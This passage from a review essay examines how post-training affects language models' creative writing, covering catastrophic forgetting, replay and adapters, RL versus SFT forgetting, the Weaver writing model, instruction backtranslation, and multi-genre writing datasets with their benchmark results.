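They invented people with birthdays, employers and other attributes, and trained a new model on statements about 100,000 of them. They fine-tuned it to answer questions about these people, then fine-tuned it again on questions about 20,000 new ones. Within 150 steps of this second fine-tuning, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The gradients for the two tasks pointed in opposite directions at this stage, as in the harmful case above.

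To check whether the model had lost the facts, the team retrained it for one pass on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining questions did not contain the answers to the test questions, so a model that had lost the facts would have failed. Accuracy recovered to nearly 100% when the team retrained the model from 150 steps into the second fine-tuning, and to 96% when they retrained it from the end. Most of the apparent forgetting was therefore a change in the model's default behavior, though it may have lost a few facts by the end.

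Similarly, Reynolds (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training*, trained a 250-million-parameter model only on mathematics, and its accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 81.0% to 16.5%. Guessing among the task's three possible answers would score about 33%, so the model had probably stopped giving answers in the required form. The low score is therefore little evidence about whether it still understands the sentences.

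Jo's results also look more like a shifted default than a lost ability. The scarecrow joke is old, and the pretraining data probably contained its punchline (he was outstanding in his field) as often as its set-up. Two thirds of the stories still reached an end. But Jo did not test this directly by trying to restore the old behaviour, for example by blocking the end marker for a few sentences or retraining briefly on complete stories.

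*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) offers some evidence about where in the network post-training changes creative writing. It describes resetting selected layers of post-trained assistants to their pretrained weights. Across jokes, poems and stories, this raised output diversity by 42.5% on average and lowered judged quality by 2.1%. The layers that kept their post-training evidently still worked with the restored ones. But because the method brings back old weights, it can't show that the altered weights still held the ability to write more diversely.

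### The alignment tax and its remedies

OpenAI met this problem when it trained InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that preference training made the model worse at several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. They called this loss an alignment tax. Their remedy was to mix pretraining text back into reinforcement learning, which added one term to the usual objective of reward minus KL penalty:

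γ × average log P(pretraining text)

The pretraining term falls when the model becomes worse at predicting ordinary text, so training now favors preserving that ability. The coefficient γ sets the term's weight. Mixing in pretraining text removed most of the losses and worked better than a stronger KL penalty. The tests did not cover fiction, which pretraining text includes.

The same idea works in SFT, where researchers call it replay. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simple model that mixes an old behaviour with a new one. If the data contains only the new behaviour, the loss is smallest when the old one's share is zero, even though the model could represent both. This corresponds to the invented example of plain and literary stories, with no literary stories in the data. Adding examples of the old behaviour raises its optimal share above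 zero. When Reynolds mixed mathematics and sentence-comparison examples in equal parts, the model reached 86.2% on sentence comparison and did as well at mathematics as before.

How much of each kind of data to mix is less clear. In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data Composition* (2023), Dong, Yuan and colleagues trained LLaMA models on different amounts of mathematics, code and general chat data. Mixing the datasets improved several abilities at once when each dataset was small, but the datasets interfered with one another when they were large. Chat ability levelled off after roughly 1,000 examples, while mathematics and code kept improving with more data. Training on one skill after another caused the models to forget earlier skills, which the team reduced by including a little mathematics and code in a final stage of chat training. Only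 ten of the 80 questions in their test of chat ability are writing tasks, so the test could easily have missed a decline in fiction writing.

Developers can also limit how far the weights move. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million values, while an adapter of rank 8 has about 65,500. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on general instruction data. At each position in a response, they checked how the pretrained model would have ranked the token that the fine-tuned model chose. The models with adapters mostly chose the tokens that the pretrained model would have chosen, and differed mainly at the start of each sentence. Full fine-tuning changed the probabilities throughout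 the response.

A model with an adapter trained on 1,000 examples also gave more factual and useful answers than a model fully fine-tuned on 326,000. Ghosh and colleagues did not score stories separately. An adapter should preserve more of the pretrained model's prose, but it might still change how sentences begin, which is a noticeable part of style.

### Forgetting under reinforcement learning

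Reinforcement learning, unlike ordinary SFT, trains a model on its own responses. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared how much chat models forget under each method. They trained models on one task and measured the average change in accuracy on other tasks, including mathematics and safety. The SFT responses came from a larger Llama model. All figures are in percentage points, and a negative loss means that accuracy improved slightly.

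| Model and training task | SFT: gain on the task | SFT: loss elsewhere | RL: gain on the task | RL: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
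| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The difference arose mainly because the model learned from its own current output. SFT on responses that the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting, but SFT on responses that it wrote afresh at the start of each pass through the data caused little or none. Removing the KL penalty changed little in most settings.

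A model already gives its own responses a fair probability, so learning from them requires smaller changes. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that forgetting rises with the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models, measured on the new task. In a small image-classification experiment, they worked out which correct labels would keep this divergence lowest. Models trained on those labels with SFT forgot even less than models trained with reinforcement learning. By this account, the training text matters more than the algorithm, and a dataset in an unfamiliar style should do more damage than one close to the model's own style.

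*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) offers some support for this. It found that a Gemma model forgot much more than a Qwen model after SFT on responses from a larger Qwen model. But Chen and colleagues found that the link with KL divergence did not always hold, and *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's internal circuits even when its KL divergence was no lower.

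Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting within the task it trains. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), a model's chance of solving a mathematics problem at least once in 32 attempts fell during training, even on the problems it was trained on. The equivalent in writing would be a model that still produces good stories but fewer kinds of them.

A reliable reward for fiction is hard to find. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) describe a way to train a model on demonstrations without having it imitate them directly. One copy of the model, the teacher, is given a demonstration in its prompt. Another copy, the student, writes its own text and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to that text. This caused much less forgetting than SFT in tests of other skills and factual knowledge, but the tests did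 not cover fiction.

### Writing after training on mathematics

None of these comparisons of forgetting measured creative writing. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) tested it in several models that other teams had trained for mathematics. They emphasise that these models write worse than their own, which they trained on requests from real users. However, one of the mathematics models outscored both the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B and its official chat version, which scored 39.1 and 49.8 on a benchmark that runs from 0 to 100. That model, SimpleRL-Zoo, scored 53.2 and was made from the pretrained model by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The lowest-scoring mathematics model, at 40.1, was one that DeepSeek built from a Qwen model already specialised in mathematics.

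So mathematics training did not ruin SimpleRL-Zoo's writing, and may have improved it by teaching a pretrained model to answer requests. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in general chat. Reinforcement learning on 5,000 mathematics problems raised a pretrained model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, from 4.3% to 29.9%. The same amount of training on chat prompts, with responses scored by a reward model, raised it to 61.2%.

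Yin and colleagues also trained the chat version further on mathematics, which is closer to how developers specialise a finished assistant. Its win rate fell from 61.2% to 52.2%, but only to 60.4% when they used questions from many subjects instead. The wider range of questions seems to have protected chat ability, even though a program or model checked every answer against a known solution. Scores on a second chat benchmark hardly changed in either case.

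Language models judged the responses in both studies, and such judges can favour models trained to reason. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compares stories by DeepSeek-R1, trained heavily for reasoning, with stories by DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same pretrained model. Seven students of English and psychology read 20 pairs without knowing which model wrote each story. They chose R1's story 42.9% of the time, which could differ from 50% by chance. The automatic judge preferred R1's story in 19 of the 20 pairs. The higher creative-writing scores of mathematics models may therefore partly reflect the judge's preference. The small sample of human readers showed no clear harm or benefit from reasoning training.

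Bhaskar and colleagues also varied the prompts for reinforcement learning while keeping the starting model and the reward model the same. Their Llama model scored 80.9 for creative writing when trained on requests from real users, and 76.4 when trained on a random sample from a general collection that contains many mathematics problems and attempts to break safety rules.

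## Weaver: a model aligned on professional writing

In *Weaver*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) at the Chinese company AIWaves describe four models trained specifically for writing, unlike the mathematics models, for which any change in writing was a side effect. The models have 1.8 to 34 billion parameters and are intended for fiction, journalism, marketing and technical documents. Their training data came largely from popular and professional writers. The team reported that the largest model wrote better than GPT-4, which they considered the best model of the time.

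### The diagnosis

Wang and colleagues blame two stages of training for the dull prose of general-purpose models. Pretraining data includes a lot of low-quality web text, some of it machine-written. In post-training, crowdworkers write the instruction data, but most are not professional writers, and their guidelines cover only helpfulness and harmlessness. Preference training then usually compares a model's outputs with each other, so a professional's text never appears as the better response.

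The team asserted this diagnosis without testing it. They say they analysed the behaviour of models such as LLaMA and ChatGPT, but they give no results. For the claim about guidelines, they cite the InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues, which supports much of it. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote the demonstrations for SFT and ranked four to nine model outputs per prompt. It screened them on how well they recognised sensitive content, responded to it with care and agreed with the researchers' rankings, but not on literary skill. The guidelines for the final evaluation suggested deciding borderline cases by asking which answer one would rather get from a customer assistant, which is an odd criterion for judging fiction.

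The same paper shows that the data included writing tasks. The largest category of user prompts, at 45.6%, was "generation", and OpenAI's example is a request for a story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach. However, the people who wrote and ranked the answers were not chosen for their writing skill.

Anthropic's early practice fits the diagnosis less well. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), its researchers guessed that crowdworkers who wrote well would also judge answers better, and they assessed candidates partly by the sophistication of their conversations. These crowdworkers still compared pairs of model responses. Developers continue to build writing data from such pairs. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling responses from the model, scoring them with a reward model and pairing them by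 score. Some recent preference data also contains few writing tasks. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) used a language model to classify 259,922 preference pairs released with Olmo 3, and the chosen response was creative writing in only 3.1% of them.

### Trading mathematics for prose

Wang and colleagues do not name the open models they started from. The 1.8-billion and 14-billion versions have the same width and the same numbers of layers and attention heads as two models in the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), so the starting models were probably Qwen models. The team continued pretraining each model on 18 to 50 billion tokens of books, stories, news articles, academic papers and similar text from sources they had checked by hand. They used equal amounts of fiction and non-fiction, and four times as much Chinese as English.

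Wang and colleagues meant this stage to shift the model's capacity from mathematics and code to writing. They accepted the resulting losses in advance, whereas most developers treat such losses as accidents and add old data to prevent them. They did not test the model on mathematics or code, so the size of the loss is unknown. Keeping some mathematics in the mixture might have avoided the loss, as it did for Reynolds's small model, but they did not try this.

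### Turning published texts into training pairs

For SFT, the team collected human-written texts in 34 subdomains of fiction, creative non-fiction, technical writing and marketing. The subdomains include web novels of over a million words, popular posts on the social network Weibo, contracts and advertisements. The team selected texts by ratings, number of readers, upvotes and comments. These figures measure popularity, which is only loosely related to literary quality, as LIMA's team had found on Reddit.

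Wang and colleagues then used instruction backtranslation, in which GPT-4 wrote the instructions. The idea came partly from *LongForm* (Köksal, Schick and colleagues, 2023), which had applied it to documents from Wikipedia and a web corpus. The basic method produces only requests to compose a text. Wang and colleagues extended it to outlining, polishing, changing style, expanding or shortening, brainstorming and reviewing. For each combination of subdomain and task, they wrote five examples with reasoning, which GPT-4 followed for new texts.

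A polishing pair takes three steps, shown here with an invented sentence:

1. GPT-4 selects a passage from a published text, such as "The tide had covered the lower steps, and the boats knocked together in the dark."
2. It writes a worse version: "The water was very high so some of the steps were under it, and it was dark and the boats were hitting each other."
3. It infers an instruction that would lead from the worse version back to the original, such as "Make this sentence tighter and more concrete."

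The prompt contains the instruction and the worse version, and the response is the published sentence. SFT computes the loss only on the response, so it trains the model to write the published sentence, not the worse version.

Published texts rarely contain a suitable response for outlining, brainstorming or reviewing tasks, so Wang and colleagues used a further prompt to have a model write one from the text, such as an outline based on a novel. These model-written responses give the data some of the weakness that they criticise in general-purpose datasets, though probably in the tasks where style matters least.

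Backtranslation produced about 500,000 pairs. The team added examples of judging texts, using reference material, calling software tools and writing instructions, which brought the total to about a million. GPT-3.5 scored the pairs, and the team kept the best 400,000, 400 times as many as in LIMA. The scores covered the quality and diversity of the instruction and how well the response matched it. They didn't cover the prose of the response, and the team relied on the original selection by popularity for that.

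### Constitutional DPO

In the preference stage, Wang and colleagues used a method they called Constitutional DPO to address the third part of the diagnosis, that a model learns only from comparisons of its own outputs. Professional writers and editors wrote over 200 principles for different kinds of text. One, for fiction, is that the point of view should stay consistent with the outline or the preceding text. For each principle, the experts also supplied one example that follows it, one that breaks it, and an explanation of both.

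The team then took the 500 highest-rated examples from each subdomain as the chosen responses. To create each rejected response, a GPT model identified the principle that best explained why the chosen text was good, then rewrote the text to violate that principle while changing as little else as possible. The team reports 25,000 pairs, although 500 texts from each of 34 subdomains would make only 17,000.

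Small alterations have an advantage in DPO because the loss terms for two texts cancel until the texts first differ. If the altered copy of a story slips from the third person into the first in its fifth sentence, the first four sentences do not affect the loss. Two independently written stories would differ from the first line, so training would also reward incidental differences in the better story's length, setting or names.

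However, Weaver learns little from such a pair about the prose the two texts share, so any improvement in general style had to come mostly from the earlier stages. Because a person wrote the original passage and a GPT model wrote its replacement, Weaver may also learn to avoid GPT's phrasing along with the intended fault.

DPO can also fail when the two responses in a pair are very similar. The loss depends only on the preferred response's probability relative to the other's, so it can fall while both become less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained a small model to prefer "No" to "Never" as the answer to a single prompt. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained most. In a larger test, they trained Llama 3 8B to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. The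 effect was strongest for pairs whose responses had similar representations in the model, and removing those pairs largely prevented the harm. Wang and colleagues do not report whether the probability of their professional texts rose or fell.

Human-written responses can also cause problems. When Index SLM was trained with human-written refusals as the chosen responses to unsafe requests, it suffered catastrophic forgetting and refused too often. The model had assigned these refusals very low probability. Training on refusals it had written itself caused neither problem. Weaver was probably better prepared, because its chosen responses came from the data it had just been trained on in SFT.

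Other researchers have built preference pairs from unaltered human texts. *Suri* (2024) keeps the human text as the response and corrupts the instruction, so the model learns which of two instructions the text fulfils. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) pairs 280 paragraphs of New Yorker fiction with versions that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote from a summary of the plot and style, and treats the original paragraph as the better one. These pairs contrast an author's overall style with a model's, but they cannot isolate a single fault.

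### Scores from GPT-4 and from professional writers

To test the models, AIWaves built WriteBench, a set of more than 1,000 Chinese instructions from the same four domains as the training data. A separate team within the company collected them. GPT-4 rated the answers out of 10 for style, relevance and creativity. It gave the 34-billion-parameter Weaver 7.71 for creativity and its own answers 6.32. For relevance, it gave Weaver 8.96 and its own answers 9.45. A bias toward its own answers is therefore unlikely to explain Weaver's lead in creativity.

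A fairer comparison is with general chat models of the same size:

| Parameters | Weaver, creativity | General chat model, creativity | Weaver, relevance | General chat model, relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion | 7.71 | 6.26 (Yi) | 8.96 | 9.17 |
| 14 billion | 7.30 | 5.89 (Qwen) | 8.45 | 8.85 |
| 6 billion | 5.89 | 6.00 (Yi) | 8.81 | 8.67 |
| 1.8 billion | 6.35 | 5.66 (Qwen) | 8.38 | 7.86 |

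The two largest versions gained about 1.4 points in creativity and lost a little in relevance. The 6-billion-parameter version gained nothing in creativity and scored below Weaver's 1.8-billion-parameter version, despite the same amount of continued pretraining. Wang and colleagues do not explain this. If professional data reliably made models more creative, the 6-billion-parameter version should have improved too.

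Human judges provide stronger evidence. *UniCreative* (2026) argues that comparing two texts is more reliable in creative writing than giving a score such as 8 out of 10, which means little without a fixed reference. Wang and colleagues recruited 44 professional Chinese writers and editors, who made 3,540 such comparisons between the largest Weaver and four other models. On a chess-style rating scale, Weaver reached 1,576 overall, ahead of GPT-4 (1,501) and GLM-4 (1,521). Its 75-point lead over GPT-4 corresponds to winning about 61% of comparisons on the usual form of this scale. For fiction alone, the lead was 149 points, or about 70%.

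The professionals agreed with GPT-4 that Weaver was the most creative of the five models, but they disagreed about relevance. GPT-4 had ranked itself second and Baidu's ERNIE-Bot 4.0 last, while the professionals ranked Weaver first, ERNIE-Bot second and GPT-4 last. GPT-4's low mark for Weaver's relevance is therefore weak evidence that the training made Weaver worse at following instructions. But the professionals may not have judged each quality separately either, since Weaver's ratings for creativity, style, relevance and fluency all fell between 1,588 and 1,593.

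In a user study, five professional writers each wrote one story of about 6,000 words with Weaver and another with GPT-4. An editor preferred the Weaver story in four cases and could not decide in the fifth. If the models were equally good, one of them would still win all four decided cases by chance about one time in eight.

Wang and colleagues give two incompatible figures for the writers' productivity. In their introduction, they report an improvement of 47% over GPT-4, but when describing the study they report an improvement of around three times. Even if the 47% were a cut in working time, output per hour would have risen by only 89%. The writers attributed the gain partly to prose that needed less editing and partly to Weaver's speed, which is unrelated to the quality of its training data.

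Newer models have since replaced all the models in these tests, so Weaver's scores can show what its training achieved in early 2024, but not whether a specialised model would beat a current general one.

### What could have caused the improvement

Weaver differed from the general chat models in three ways: further pretraining on literary and professional text, SFT on popular human writing, and preference pairs with a human text as the better response. Wang and colleagues tested only the finished models. A model with the further pretraining and ordinary chat data might have done almost as well, and so might one with the new SFT data but no further pretraining. To isolate the effect of coverage, they would have needed to fine-tune copies of one base model on the same tasks, with crowdworkers' responses for one copy and professionals' for another.

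The choice of benchmark may also have helped Weaver, since its developers trained it mostly on Chinese and chose test domains that matched its data. The results may not carry over to English. Preference judgments also don't distinguish better writing from greater correctness. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tries to separate the two with 1,800 pairs of texts in English or Chinese, which human experts filtered to leave differences of taste.

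WriteBench also compares only default writing. Every model received the same plain instructions, and nobody tried prompting GPT-4 for a less predictable style. Wang and colleagues describe alignment as unlocking skills that the pretrained models already had, since those models could write human-like text after a well-written opening. This idea is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis, but it is hard to check here because Weaver's continued pretraining may have added new skills before alignment began.

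They also suspect that GLM-4 and ERNIE-Bot were less creative because their developers had trained them on GPT's answers, which is another explanation based on coverage. The fiction ratings fit this, with GPT-4 at 1,507 for creativity and GLM-4 at 1,391. Over all four domains, however, GLM-4 scored slightly higher, and the team had no access to either model's training data.

### Why backtranslation worked

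Backtranslation succeeded for Weaver but failed in the LongWriter experiment, where Bai and colleagues wanted longer answers. Wang and colleagues wanted more creative answers from Weaver and reported no scores for length, so their results do not show that Weaver's data would have produced longer answers in the LongWriter experiment.

The source texts probably mattered too. Weaver used published or popular work, from which GPT-4 could select a suitable passage, while many of LongWriter's source texts were raw web text. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024) tested ways to improve web text before using it as a response in *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*. With 51,200 examples, a Llama 2 model won 87.4% of comparisons on a chat benchmark when trained on the best-matched web texts, and 90.5% when trained on unfiltered texts that a chat model had rewritten.

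Rewriting would partly defeat Weaver's purpose, though, because it moves texts closer to the assistant's style. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the raw web texts scored 0.03 against the chat model's answers, and the rewritten ones scored 0.34. Rewriting may help with practical questions, but it would be a poor way to preserve a novelist's prose.

The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the starting model. When Quan and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on the same backtranslated human texts, the quality score assigned by GPT-4o rose from 81.7 to 85.7 for a Qwen model but fell from 79.4 to 43.0 for a Llama model. They suspect the cause is that the two models' pretraining data contained different proportions of human writing, though other differences between the models could also explain the result. If they are right, Weaver's continued pretraining may have helped by exposing the model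 to human prose before SFT trained it to imitate that prose.

The invented instructions have become more detailed since then. *HSS-Synth* (2026) has a model write instructions that specify the original text's genre, main points, structure and narrative voice, so that a writer following them would produce something very similar. This ties the response more closely to the request, but few people who want a story describe it so fully. Bai and colleagues had already suspected that their own data did not match real requests.

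## Adding missing genres to instruction data

Weaver's developers picked its 34 subdomains by hand, so they had to guess what ordinary instruction data lacks. *Aligning Instruction Tuning with Pre-training* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to compute the gaps by comparing a model's instruction data with its pretraining text. Two later projects, one Chinese and one English, again used lists of genres and collected or generated examples for each.

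### Finding the gaps by computer

The method embeds the SFT examples and a sample of the pretraining texts, then reduces each vector to two coordinates. Every text becomes a point on a map. The density of instruction data at a point z is

density(z) = 1/(n × h²) × Σⱼ K((z − zⱼ)/h)

Here z₁ to zₙ are the positions of the SFT examples, h sets how far each one's influence reaches, and K is a bell-shaped function with its peak at zero. The density is high where many SFT examples are nearby. A pretraining text counts as missing from the instruction data if the density at its position is below 0.7. In a second version, it counts as missing if pretraining texts are denser there than SFT examples.

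A larger chat model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then writes two questions based on each missing text, scores them for clarity and difficulty, and answers the high-scoring ones with the text as background. Liang and colleagues added these pairs to the original instruction data and fine-tuned three open models. Average scores over eight benchmarks rose by 3.8 points for OLMo, 1.1 for MAP-Neo and 0.9 for Pythia. Some individual scores fell, and MAP-Neo's dropped 6.1 points on one of the coding tests.

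The eight benchmarks cover formal instructions, general knowledge, science, code, common sense and school mathematics, but none measures writing. The closest to fiction is HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. OLMo gained 4.6 points on it and MAP-Neo lost 3.9.

The gaps were also nonliterary. Liang and colleagues give code and scientific papers as examples. Even if the map had revealed a missing literary genre, the rewriting step would probably have removed it, because it would have turned a ghost story into questions about its plot or theme, with explanatory answers. Instruction backtranslation would have kept the story itself as the response.

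Adding rewritten pairs equal to only 1% of the original dataset raised OLMo's average score from 42.1 to 45.8. The average peaked at 46.1 with 2% and fell to 43.8 with 70%. The team suspects that the rewritten pairs are of lower quality than the original ones. To test whether the gain came only from imitating a stronger model, the team also replaced the original data with rewritten texts on similar subjects. The model trained on those texts scored 0.6 points below the one trained on the original data, so imitation alone does not explain the improvement.

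### Human texts in 51 Chinese genres

*COIG-Writer* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2025) kept the published text as the response. The project collected texts from Chinese forums, blogs and social media and trained 100 university students to annotate them. For each text, a student wrote a prompt that could have led to it, then the reasoning a writer might have followed from prompt to text, including choices of structure, tone and cultural reference. Eight experts in Chinese literature checked the results. This is instruction backtranslation done by people instead of a model, although the students were given model-written analyses of the texts to speed up their work. The reasoning is a reconstruction, since nobody asked the original writers how they had worked.

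The dataset's 1,665 examples are spread unevenly across 51 genres. It contains 124 social media posts and 74 advertisements, but only ten eulogies, two product manuals and one piece of internet jargon.

The team fine-tuned copies of the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these examples plus different amounts of general data. Half of the general data was Chinese and half English, and much of it was reasoning generated by other models. They trained another copy on 20,000 general examples alone. Four graduate evaluators compared the copies' answers to 204 Chinese and 353 English writing prompts without knowing which copy had produced each answer. The win rates below are against the copy trained only on general data.

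| General examples added | Writing examples as share of total | English examples as share of total | Win rate, Chinese | Win rate, English | English prompts answered with Chinese text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 35.8% | 23.5% | 12.2% |
| 2,000 | 45% | 27% | 42.2% | 30.0% | 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 14% | 43% | 50.0% | 42.2% | 1.4% |
| 20,000 | 7.7% | 46% | 62.7% | 46.5% | 1.1% |

In the largest mixture, the writing data was spread thinly. An average batch of 32 examples contained about 2.5 writing examples and 29.5 general ones. One of the 128 poems appeared about every five batches and a eulogy about every 68. Without general data, a eulogy would have appeared about every five batches. But training made three passes through the data whatever the mixture, so it always used each eulogy exactly three times. Adding general data put more examples between the eulogies and lengthened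 training from 156 weight updates to 2,031.

COIG-Writer concludes that creative data is effective only when mixed with at least 12 times as much general data. Its experiment can't establish this threshold because the number of writing examples was the same in every mixture. Raising the ratio therefore increased the total amount of training too, and the best mixture was the largest one tested.

Only the last row isolates the effect of the writing examples, because both copies in it learned from the same 20,000 general examples. Adding the 1,665 writing examples clearly helped in Chinese. In English, 46.5% is close enough to an even split to be chance, so the result shows neither a gain nor a reliable loss. The comparison left out the untuned chat model, so it doesn't show whether any of this training improved on that model. The team also credits the written-out reasoning for better plots,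 but did not train a copy on the same texts without the reasoning.

The last column looks like another shifted default. When trained only on Chinese, the model answered about one in eight English prompts with Chinese text, and adding 1,000 English examples prevented most of this. The model probably knew English already, so the examples did not have to teach it the language.

### What lexical diversity predicted

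The COIG-Writer team also measured the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words in a text divided by the total. In Chinese, the copy trained only on general data had the highest ratio, 0.678, but lost to the copy trained on the largest mixture, which had a ratio of 0.593. The team infers that varied vocabulary goes with worse writing, and suggests that a model may vary its words to compensate for weak logic.

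The other copies contradict this. The one trained only on writing examples had the lowest ratio, 0.522, and was the worst. Its ratio was lowest even though its texts were shorter than the general copy's, and short texts normally have higher ratios because words have less room to recur. Averaging each copy's win rate over its four opponents gives a positive correlation with the type-token ratio, about 0.5, but five models are too few to establish a correlation in either direction. In English, the general copy and the largest mixture had the same ratio, 0.590, so the ratio could not predict which of them readers would prefer.

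*Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) found that instruction tuning increased the diversity of words but reduced the diversity of sentence structure and meaning, so vocabulary is also a poor guide to variety.

### From stories to thirteen genres

English creative writing datasets had consisted mostly of stories. In *Scaling Creative Writing Beyond Story-Centric Data with Attribute-Guided Genre Expansion*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out that people also ask for rap verses, film scripts and game designs, which have formal rules that a model can't learn from stories. They built the Multi-Genre Collection, which has 50,000 examples in 13 genres. Stories make up 13.6% of it and each of the other twelve genres 6.8%. The rest is forms such as diaries and comic scripts.

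The prompts take their themes from people and their form from a list of attributes:

1. For each genre, GPT-5 extracts the features that can vary from encyclopedia entries and writing manuals, and the researchers correct the list by hand. Rap has rhyme scheme and flow, for example. A genre ends up with between 5 and 15 attributes.
2. A program draws five prompts with their stories from the Reddit forum WritingPrompts, and a random selection of the genre's attributes.
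3. GPT-5-mini receives all this and writes five new prompts in the target genre. One might ask for a rap verse about urban loneliness with an AABB rhyme scheme.
4. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model than the ones in training, writes the responses. Another Qwen model scores them, and the program drops the pairs with unusually low scores.

Each prompt specifies a random number of the genre's attributes, with every number from none to all equally likely. If a genre has ten attributes, on average one prompt in eleven leaves the form open and the same share specifies all ten. The data therefore covers both vague and detailed requests, which backtranslated prompts often don't.

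Chang and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models on the collection. They also trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 random examples from it and on the same number from two other writing datasets, LongWriter-6k and DeepWriting. All scores come from model judges.

| Model and added training | Arena Hard, creative writing | WritingBench | Collection's own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 2.9 | 43.7 | 44.4 |
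| Llama 3.1 8B, full collection | 33.0 | 60.6 | 68.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B, none | 10.4 | 52.7 | 64.9 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B, full collection | 22.9 | 59.4 | 66.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 8.0 | 56.1 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, full collection | 34.2 | 63.6 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, 2,000 from the collection | 7.5 | 59.1 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, 2,000 from LongWriter-6k | 7.0 | 56.4 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, 2,000 from DeepWriting | 4.9 | 55.5 | 65.9 |

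At equal size, the collection did better than LongWriter-6k and DeepWriting, but on Arena Hard it led LongWriter-6k by only half a point, and the untuned model scored higher than the models trained on either. The order was the same when people rated responses to fifty prompts, with 59.3 for the collection, 57.7 for LongWriter-6k and 56.9 for DeepWriting.

Genre coverage is unlikely to explain the full collection's large gain on Arena Hard. A random sample of 2,000 examples contains about 136 raps, 136 film scripts and 271 stories, so it covers the same genres in the same proportions as the full collection. Yet Qwen3-8B scored 7.5 on Arena Hard after training on the sample and 34.2 after training on the full collection. The sample led to a better score on the collection's own test, which covers all 13 genres. Most of the Arena Hard gain probably comes from more training on a much stronger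 model's responses. The judge may also give higher scores to that model's style.

Neither rival dataset is limited to stories. The only comparison with story-only data is on variety, which Chang and colleagues measured by counting how many of a model's outputs differed in meaning or function. The score rose from 3.87 to 3.93 with four genres, 4.26 with eight, 4.56 with twelve and 4.81 with all of them. This is the paper's best evidence for the value of adding genres, but the paper describes the 3.87 baseline both as story-only training and as zero genres. It also doesn't report whether the number of examples stayed fixed as genres were added. If it grew, some of the extra variety may have come from the additional examples.

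### Do new genres help the others?

How much a model improved on the added genres depended on what it could already do. Llama gained 24 points on the collection's own test, while EXAONE and Qwen3 gained less than two, perhaps because they could already write most of the genres without the added data.

In the Chinese experiment, a handful of examples was not enough to teach the model the strangest genres. Every copy failed at least 85% of the time at homophonic wordplay and at "crazy literature", a deliberately unhinged internet style that they all wrote too formally. Advertisements and slogans improved with the largest mixture, as the model began to include classical poetry and idioms. Readers saw no difference in manuals and proposals. These results are only rough impressions because there were only about four Chinese test prompts per genre.

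None of these studies held a genre out of training to test whether training on the others improved the model's writing in it. Arena Hard and WritingBench supply new prompts, but their genres overlap with the collection's. For example, one Arena Hard prompt asks for song lyrics. A proper test would train one copy of a model on stories and another on twelve genres, with the same number of examples from the same source, and compare them on the thirteenth. LIMA wrote a marketing plan after training on six examples of other structured documents, which suggests that some formal skills would carry over.

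Transfer between languages has been studied more, and the evidence goes against the COIG-Writer team's claim that creative ability is bound to a culture. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) describes adjusting a model's internal activations in a direction associated with figurative language. Directions found in one language also worked in others, raising the average score for figurative language from 12.1% to 20.4%. In *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), much of the improvement from reinforcement learning in one language carried over to the other languages, and training in Bengali gave the best transfer to Chinese for two Qwen models. Neither study tested whole stories. But their results make it more likely that 1,665 Chinese examples were too few, or too specific to Chinese forms, than that creative skills cannot transfer between languages. The COIG-Writer team says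 its experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

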